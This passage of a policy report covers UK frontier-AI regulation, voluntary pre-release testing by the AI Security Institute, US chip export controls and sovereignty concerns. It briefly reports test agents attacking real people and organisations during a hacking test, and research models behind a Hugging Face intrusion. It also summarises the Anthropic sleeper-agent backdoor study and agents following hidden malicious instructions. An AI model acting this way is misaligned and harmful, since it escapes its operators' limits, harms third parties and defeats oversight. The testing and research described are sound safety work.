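A dispute over copyright then delayed AI safety legislation. Ministers had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. Musicians and writers were furious, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to use a data bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. The government got its bill through in June 2025 by promising reports on the subject. Kyle now wanted one AI bill covering both safety and copyright, so rules on risks such as bioweapons had to wait until the copyright dispute was settled. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker complained that the copyright problem "continues to be kicked down the road" (Parallel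 Parliament, 2026).

There was also a respectable argument for flexibility, since a bill drafted in 2024 would very likely have used a compute threshold, and several leading models since then were trained with less compute than California's threshold. But this doesn't justify having no regulator, because the law can let a regulator update the details, as the EU does.

Divisions within the government were also an obstacle to regulation. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, spread responsibility for technology across several departments. By October, ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

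### How voluntary testing works

The AI Security Institute depends on private arrangements with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. Its staff try to get a model to give dangerous help. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that they work under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. Testing with these filters off can uncover dangerous knowledge that China's filing tests miss.

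Suppose the institute's staff find after six days that a simple trick gets a model to explain how to make a virus more dangerous. They tell the developer, which can fix the weakness, delay the launch, or decide the risk is acceptable and release the model on schedule. The institute can't order a fix or a delay. It could publish a warning, but the developer might then not share its next model with the institute. METR's staff described the same soft pressure to California's senators.

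The arrangement does well on expertise. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with attracting skilled staff despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. A fixed vulnerability is better evidence of reduced risk than a published safety plan, but outsiders rarely learn how many vulnerabilities developers fixed or how serious they were.

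This approach is also fast. The institute can ask for any model that worries it, however little compute went into training it, without waiting for a legislature to redefine "frontier". It can also replace a test as soon as models can pass it. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools got through the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours in 2026. An act of Parliament that named that test as the standard would already need amending.

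The institute made a serious mistake of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed odd data transfers during a hacking test and found that agents had targeted real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published an account a week later, whereas OpenAI took five weeks to publish a full report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The institute had set the conditions for its own work, and the incident shows that permissive testing is itself hazardous.

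### When a developer says no

The institute's access to models was patchy from the start. In May 2024, the Commons technology committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs suggested that the next government publicly name any developer that refused access, according to the committee's statement on Wired-Gov. Naming developers would put pressure on those that care about their reputation in Britain, but it wouldn't itself give the institute access to any models.

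The more serious refusal came in September 2026. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic released the model to a set of American organisations but not to the UK AI Security Institute, which it had never before left out of its pre-release tests. Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays an official's explanation to Politico: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models.

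The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. It seems to have lasted at least a month for Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had already withheld that model by 9 September.

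A weakness of this arrangement is that nobody has to act. A British statute wouldn't fully solve this. Anthropic could hardly have obeyed it while the US government was asking for the opposite, and might have kept the model out of Britain. But a statute would have given the company a reason to argue with the US government, and it would also cover developers that refuse for their own convenience.

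The timing of the tests is also only partly right because, like China's filing system, tests before release miss models that a company keeps for internal use, such as the research models that led the Hugging Face attack. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

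### What Parliament did pass

| Subject | What the law does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Makes it a crime to create one, or ask someone to create one, without consent | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025; in force since February 2026 |
| Child abuse imagery | Bans AI tools made to produce it, and lets approved testers check ordinary models for it | Crime and Policing Act 2026; the testing depends on ministers' regulations |
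| Chatbots | Applies illegal-content duties to chatbots that search the web or let users share material | Online Safety Act 2023; duties in force since March 2025, with a newer power to extend them to other chatbots by regulation |
| Automated decisions | Allows them more widely, with rights to information, human review and challenge | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025; in force since February 2026 |

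The deepfake offence closed a small gap in the law of England and Wales. Sharing a fake intimate image without consent was already a crime, but that law did not cover someone who made one and kept it. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, campaigned for a change and introduced her own bill, and the government put an offence into its data bill. Ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026, and hurried only after people began using Grok to make undressed images of women on X. The offence applies to the person who requests the image, whereas the EU's new ban applies to the companies that provide such systems.

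The new act's testing power lets ministers authorise AI developers and charities to check whether a model will produce indecent images of children. Making such an image is a crime in Britain even if the image is fake, so a safety team that ran this check without authorisation risked committing the offence. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds these images and gets them taken down, counted 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. Even under this power, developers can decline to test their models.

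Parliament's starting point for regulating chatbots was the Online Safety Act, a law about social media. The Act covers search engines and services on which users see one another's content. A chatbot that searches the web is therefore covered, but one that only talks privately to a single user may not be, however harmful its replies are. Ministers promised in February 2026 to close this gap and took a power to do so by regulation.

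By contrast, the rule on automated decisions relaxes the requirements on companies. Suppose a British supermarket lets software reject every job applicant who scores below 60, with no meaningful human involvement. Under the old rule, it generally needed the applicant's explicit consent, a contract that made the automation necessary, or specific legal permission. Now it can usually rely on its ordinary business interests, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must still tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide a human to intervene if they ask. Like the rights in Colorado's new act, these safeguards help with individual mistakes more than with disparate impact.

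The laws on fake intimate images were easier to pass because the victims were identifiable. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude can tell a minister what happened to her, and hardly anyone in Parliament will defend the man who made it. It also helped that sharing these images was already an offence. Drafters could extend the law to creating them without setting up a regulator or defining a frontier model, and could add the clause to a bill already before Parliament. Police can also charge someone in the UK without worrying that an American company will withdraw its product.

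The change on automated decisions passed for other reasons, mainly that businesses wanted it and the government thought it would help growth. A frontier AI bill had neither advantage. The harms it would address were hypothetical until recently, and it would bind the companies ministers hoped to attract.

### Two committees ask for a law

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a 14 September report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused". It objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a problem. The committee's 20 recommendations include due-diligence duties for developers and a ban on inferring people's emotions, according to Rijo's *UK government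 faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

This is mostly the discrimination picture of AI risk. The committee worries about prisoners being profiled and workers being unfairly disciplined, and a bill focused on those cases might do nothing about an escaped research model. The business committee, reporting two months later, starts from frontier models and asks for incident reports, powers over access and a way to stop a release. Both committees want legislation, but a single bill satisfying both would be very large, and Kyle's attempt to combine safety with copyright is a discouraging precedent.

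### International principles first

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might be approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute had warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

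Burnham's answer is a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and quickly report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

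The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended the decision to wait in a BBC interview on 6 December. He argued that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He thinks compulsory testing before release would be counterproductive because developers might keep their best models out of Britain. Constantin adds that officials fear the institute could lose its early access if a new regulator were created.

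Reynolds is right that Britain has little leverage. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British launch is worth far less to them than a European one. But the September episode weakens his argument about access, because the institute lost access even though there was no British law to provoke anyone. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wants testing before release to become the norm but hasn't asked for a statute.

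The compact's obvious difficulty, according to Krasodomski (2026) in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, is the need to bring in the US and China. Both signed the Bletchley declaration, so it isn't hopeless, but the declaration required nothing of them. If they agree only to principles, some government will still have to make those principles binding on companies. Britain would also be asking other countries to accept reporting and independent checks that it doesn't require at home.

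The government may be less opposed to legal powers than Reynolds sounded. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill had not become law when Burnham spoke. A power to inspect would be much narrower than a duty to submit every model, but a developer that refused an inspection would be breaking the law.

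A duty to report incidents would be even easier to defend. The bill already requires essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and frontier developers have to report some incidents to California. Sending the UK government a similar report would take them little extra work, and they would struggle to present it as a reason to keep their models out of Britain.

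## Sovereignty and the controls on chips, investment and foreign models

In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold their new models from Britain's AI testers, who could do nothing to stop it. European officials who talk about AI sovereignty often have this kind of event in mind. Officials in Washington worry more that China will match American AI and use it against the United States. Both concerns lead governments to intervene in the trade in chips and models, but for different purposes.

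### A dangerous rival and an unreliable supplier

In the first threat model, a rival country's companies buy or rent advanced chips and train a powerful model. The country's army or spies then use the model to design weapons or break into networks. The threatened government can try to cut off the rival's access to chips or money.

In the second, a country's ministries, hospitals and businesses come to rely on foreign chips, cloud services or models. The supplier, perhaps on its government's orders, then withdraws the product or reads the data. The dependent country can refuse the product or pay for one of its own.

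| Instrument | Threat | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for exporting AI chips | Rival | Law |
| US limits on investment in Chinese AI | Rival | Law |
| Three chip bills attached to the US defence bill | Rival | Proposals |
| Bans on Chinese AI in government systems | Dependence | Law for the Pentagon and several states, with wider bans proposed |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Dependence | Proposal |
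| China's push for domestic chips | Dependence | Official pressure and state spending |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Dependence | Spending |

When Washington refuses to sell chips to one country, other buyers learn that it could refuse them too. Export controls can therefore make dependence on US suppliers look riskier.

### How the US measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

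*TPP = 2 × M × L*

*M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *L* is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The 2 is there because each step consists of two operations. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, performs about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for those.

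The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to send China a chip that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China. It matched the calculating speed of the newer H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

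In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies selling several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. A chip of that density needed a licence only if its TPP reached 2,400.

The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but it could read its memory faster than an H100, and memory speed often matters more when a company runs a finished model for its customers. Total processing performance (TPP) was therefore a reasonable trigger for controls on chips used in training, but a poorer one for chips used to run finished models.

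### The diffusion rule and the control on model weights

A Chinese company that can't import chips directly may be able to get them through another country. In the last week of its term, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. Eighteen partners, including Japan and Germany, would have faced few limits. Exports to China would have stayed almost entirely blocked, and most other countries would have had a national quota equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The countries with quotas included Poland and Portugal, even though they share the EU single market with Germany.

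The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights, covering unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reasoning was that restricting chips achieves little if a company can send the finished model abroad. But a licence requirement does not prevent theft, which is the most likely way for China to get such weights. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than the threshold, so the control would not have covered them.

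Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the classification for model weights.

### Selling to China in 2026

The Trump administration has been less consistent about China itself. It blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that America should sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to its technology. He wanted a rival to develop the kind of dependence that worries European governments.

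In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, doesn't because its TPP is about 36,000.

Figures made public on 19 November show that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that, despite these approvals, Nvidia has stopped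 selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and sending its training data over the internet. Until recently, US controls mostly applied to the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends them to rented computing.

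An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later must get a licence itself. BIS is unusually explicit about the threat behind this rule, saying that Chinese companies could train or run models that support the development of weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

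According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million. About 760 H200s reach that total, and they would take around a year to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% of their top speed. The limit therefore covers anyone training a frontier model in one place.

The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so it may work less well against a company that only wants to run a model. Training is hard to divide among unconnected sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a chatbot company can easily split its users among separate sites.

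The rule exempts the recommender systems of shops and social networks, which BIS doesn't regard as the same kind of threat to national security. China's regulator, by contrast, wrote its first AI rules for these systems because it thought they threatened social order. The exemption could be hard to enforce, since chips used to rank videos can also train a chatbot.

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. An exporter could therefore ship chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to ship the same chips to a Malaysian company's data centre.

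Another control shows how much these rules depend on diplomacy. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. China could apply pressure too, because American factories need its rare-earth metals, and that November the two governments suspended some of their measures as part of a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension of the ownership rule until 10 January 2027.

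### The chip bills in Congress

A scandal at Nvidia gave supporters of tighter controls an opportunity. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, resigned on 12 November over an affair with an executive whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump vouched for him (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). The Justice and Commerce Departments were already investigating whether Nvidia's customers had illegally forwarded chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal.

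Congress is considering three bills, and Faisal describes what each would do:

- The **AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The **Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
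- The **MATCH Act** would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add all three measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safety, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures will pass.

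A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. This would expose a missing shipment but wouldn't identify who was renting the chip, so the tracking bill needs the remote-access rules alongside it.

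The machine controls may be the strongest part of the package. Smugglers can hide chips in luggage, but a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, can be the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by its maker's engineers. An earlier text would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened it so that ASML would need American permission instead.

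Supporters include Scissors and Wong (2026), who argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, replies in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence bill should omit the chip measures because they would hurt the American AI chip industry. China's government had denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

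The case against the bills goes beyond protecting Nvidia's profits. Those profits pay for research on the next generation of chips, and customers outside China may not want hardware that reports its location to American auditors. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip and cited American proposals for tracking. The tracking rule would give China, and perhaps others, a stronger reason to distrust American chips.

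### Compute limits for investors

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, deals with money. It applies to Americans who invest in companies in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or in certain companies linked to them:

| The company's AI system | What the American investor must do |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Not invest |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences | Not invest |
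| Designed only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Not invest |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, but not in a banned category | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of the deal |

The rule has exceptions, including one for publicly traded shares. Congress wrote the programme into statute in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until early 2027 to revise the rules.

The first number is also the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, but the Treasury uses it for a different purpose. In the EU, passing 10²⁵ operations triggers tests, and a provider can argue that its model is harmless. The Treasury uses compute to identify companies whose success could strengthen a rival, and it doesn't want American investors to give them money, advice or contacts. It doesn't consider whether a Chinese chatbot would help a terrorist, so a model with excellent safeguards would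 still be off limits to those investors.

Compute is also less reliable for this purpose. The EU can designate a capable model that falls below its threshold, whereas an investor can use only the listed criteria. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so an American fund could have invested in a company with that model and only had to notify the Treasury, unless the model had a banned use. The investor would also have to find out how much compute the company planned to use, which a start-up may not know.

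The investment rule's larger problem is that Chinese developers may not lack money. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. His remark supports the chip controls fairly well but gives little support to the investment rule.

### Have the chip controls slowed China?

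Smuggling is the obvious reason to doubt that the chip controls have worked. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. They also found that BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. According to Faisal, Huang told senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

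Even so, 140,000 is about a sixth of the number of chips that BIS has approved for legal sale. If Chinese companies ever receive the approved chips, the licensing policy will have weakened the controls more than smuggling did in 2024.

China still has far less computing power than the US. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

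Two sites are not enough to compare two countries, since China may spread its chips over more sites. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the chip controls from those of the older controls on chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, which is one reason Huawei struggles to make enough good chips.

Chinese models trail by much less than 93%. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had reached each new level of capability an average of seven months after American ones. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. Efficient algorithms explain part of why the gap is smaller. Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, which chip controls can't prevent. Anthropic alleged in February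 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Critics take the short lag as proof that the controls have failed. If the danger is that China will have a model that can find software flaws or help design a weapon, a seven-month delay helps people who are repairing the software but doesn't remove the danger. Advocates answer that the best model is only part of a country's strength. If two countries have equally good models, the one with 14 times as many chips can run about 14 times as many copies to write code, conduct research or search for weaknesses in the other's networks. This argument has become stronger as companies have started using large teams of agents.

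The controls therefore seem to fit a contest over how much AI each side can use better than they fit a fear of any one dangerous model. This conclusion rests more on plausible reasoning than on measurement, because nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls.

### China's search for its own chips

The controls may have pushed China into making chips it would otherwise have bought. Huang said in October 2025 that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips from 95% to zero. Buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, and their money and bug reports help Huawei improve.

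China's 2015 industrial plan, which came before the controls, already aimed for self-sufficiency in important components. American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 made that goal more urgent. In May 2024 the state set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

When the US relaxed its controls and allowed the H20 chip back into China, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Reuters reported in November 2025 that they had also told state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction to remove foreign AI chips. Officials gave most of these instructions privately instead of publishing them as law, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict they are or when they change.

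China's behaviour counts against Lutnick's argument, because a government that turns down chips it can legally buy is unlikely to let its industry become dependent on them. The controls may still have affected self-reliance. Most likely, the controls on chips gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, while the controls on chipmaking machines limited how many good chips they could produce.

### What Europe and Britain are buying

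European governments have had several warnings about depending on American technology. The diffusion rule would have put EU countries in different groups. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the US had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it hadn't stopped serving the court itself. A month later a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

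The European Commission's main legislative answer is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which isn't law. The plan behind it, from April 2025, is to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and secure EU-based cloud services for the most critical uses. The Commission has moved faster in its own purchasing. In October 2025 it published a system for scoring the sovereignty of cloud services and used it in a tender worth up to €180 million. Scores depend on factors such as which country's law applies to a provider and where its technology comes from.

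The Commission also wants to raise €20 billion for up to five AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. If the chips come from Nvidia, the gigafactories will make Europe only partly independent of the US. An American cloud company couldn't suddenly cut off a European operator, and chips already installed would keep working, but the operator would still, in effect, need Washington's permission to replace them.

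Britain has committed up to £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit that supports domestic companies and research. If a chip and its share of a server cost £30,000, the whole sum would buy fewer than 17,000 chips. The country's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, runs on 5,448 Nvidia chips.

Critics of sovereign AI see such figures as proof that middle-sized countries are paying for inferior copies of things they could rent. That is a fair objection to any plan to match the American companies, but a hospital system doesn't need the best model to keep working through a dispute with Washington. A modest reserve of computers and trained people could be good insurance. £500 million might also help create a few companies that other countries depend on, which would give Britain bargaining power.

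### Banning models by country of origin

Governments can also restrict foreign AI. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025, and Australia and Taiwan placed similar restrictions on their own governments. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because the company wouldn't properly explain what it did with the data. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

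These bans suit the threat of spying well when they cover an app. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores data in China, where the state can demand access. An official who pastes a draft contract into the app sends it to China, whatever the model's reply. It is easy to check whether a ban applies, and the agency that has to comply controls its own phones.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called for much wider restrictions. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, they warn in their report that American companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs recommend keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models, but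 these recommendations are not yet binding.

A ban that covers the weights of Chinese models needs a rule for when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. An American company could download a Chinese model, train it further on its own data and sell it under a new name. The EU's threshold for modified models, a third of the original training compute, would hardly work as a security rule, because a hidden flaw might survive far more retraining than most companies do.

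### What changes when a model runs locally

Weights that a company runs on its own computers present a different threat from an app. The table compares three choices open to a German manufacturer:

| | Can the supplier see its data? | Can the supplier cut it off? | Could the model have hidden flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's weights on its own computers | Not if it isolates them properly | No, but newer versions may not be free | Yes |
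| An American model in an American cloud | Often, within the contract, and US authorities may demand data | Yes | Yes |

On the first two questions, the manufacturer is less exposed if it downloads Chinese weights than if it subscribes to an American model. Treating all foreign models as a single kind of risk makes this difference easy to miss.

The House chairs have a reasonable argument about the last column. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers built this backdoor deliberately, the experiment shows that a developer could hide one but is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done so.

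Ordinary carelessness is easier to document. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agents running on DeepSeek's models, using downloaded weights. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The centre belongs to the same department that runs the chip controls, and the models are now old, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test. Having the weights also lets outsiders inspect a model more thoroughly than they could a closed one.

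A company that has built its software around one family of models can also become dependent again when it wants the next version, because the developer may decide not to publish it. Alibaba released the weights of many Qwen models but in September 2025 withheld those of its largest, Qwen3-Max. The chairs warn that removing Chinese models later would take years, which is most plausible for companies that have adapted many products to them.

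A ban would deal with that by making companies switch now, and the cost would fall mainly on small firms that chose the Chinese models because they were cheap. Good American open models would give those firms a reason to switch voluntarily. They would also help the German manufacturer, because no government could withdraw a copy the company had already downloaded. The company would still have to test the American weights for hidden flaws as carefully as the Chinese ones.
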